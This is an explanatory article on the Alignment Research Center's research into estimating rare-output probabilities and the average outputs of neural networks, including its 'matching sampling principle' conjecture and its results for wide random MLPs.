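ARC is interested in estimators because the behaviour of neural networks is usually too complicated for proofs. One application is to estimate how often a network does something very rare. With a million random inputs, an event with a probability of 10^−10 or 10^−20 will almost certainly not occur, so sampling can't distinguish the two probabilities. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) poses this problem for the probability that a language model outputs a particular word or word fragment next. According to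 *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the work, methods that used the model's internal structure did better than naive sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a new way to score such estimates and a method that splits a rare event into stages. For instance, a probability of 10^−9 could be the product of nine conditional probabilities of 1/10, each large enough to measure.

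By 2025 ARC had adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output by deduction from its structure, at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. Knowing the structure can mean far fewer trials are needed. In the example in ARC's post, a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10^18 trials to observe the disaster, while estimating each condition separately and multiplying the results takes about three million.

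ARC has conjectured a "matching sampling principle": for every kind of network there is an estimator, and for every particular network a short explanation of its structure, such that the estimator does no worse than sampling when given the explanation. The estimator has to answer a question chosen at random from a large family of questions about the network, because otherwise the explanation could simply be the average.

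The argument for the conjecture is that large coincidences have reasons. Suppose a simple argument predicts that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 random samples would reveal the difference. If the gap is too large to be chance, something in the circuit must cause it. Perhaps some parts share inputs, which can be included in an explanation, or perhaps only ten of the input bits matter, in which case the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations. The reasoning is plausible, but it relies on the unproved assumption that every such gap has an explanation short enough to write down.

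ARC reported in the same post that in 2025 it had matched sampling for several random problems. These included finding what share of a space lies on the chosen side of many random planes, as well as problems about random logical formulas and the permanent of a random matrix, which ARC had difficulty with the year before.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) extends this to simple neural networks. In an MLP, or multilayer perceptron, each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a fixed function to them. The paper gives theorems and experiments for networks with random weights, as they are before training. According to *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the new estimates significantly outperform sampling for wide networks. The method carries an approximate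 probability distribution from layer to layer and never runs the network on a particular input. It is a refined form of cumulant propagation, which ARC had judged inadequate as a general estimator in 2022.

This result covers the easier part of the problem, because random weights have no learned structure to explain. The announcement compares it to the base case of a proof by induction, with training as the inductive step, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects to be much harder. One idea is to explain a trained network by describing a more structured distribution from which its weights could have been drawn. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on even a 432-parameter network from *AlgZoo*, its collection of very small trained networks.
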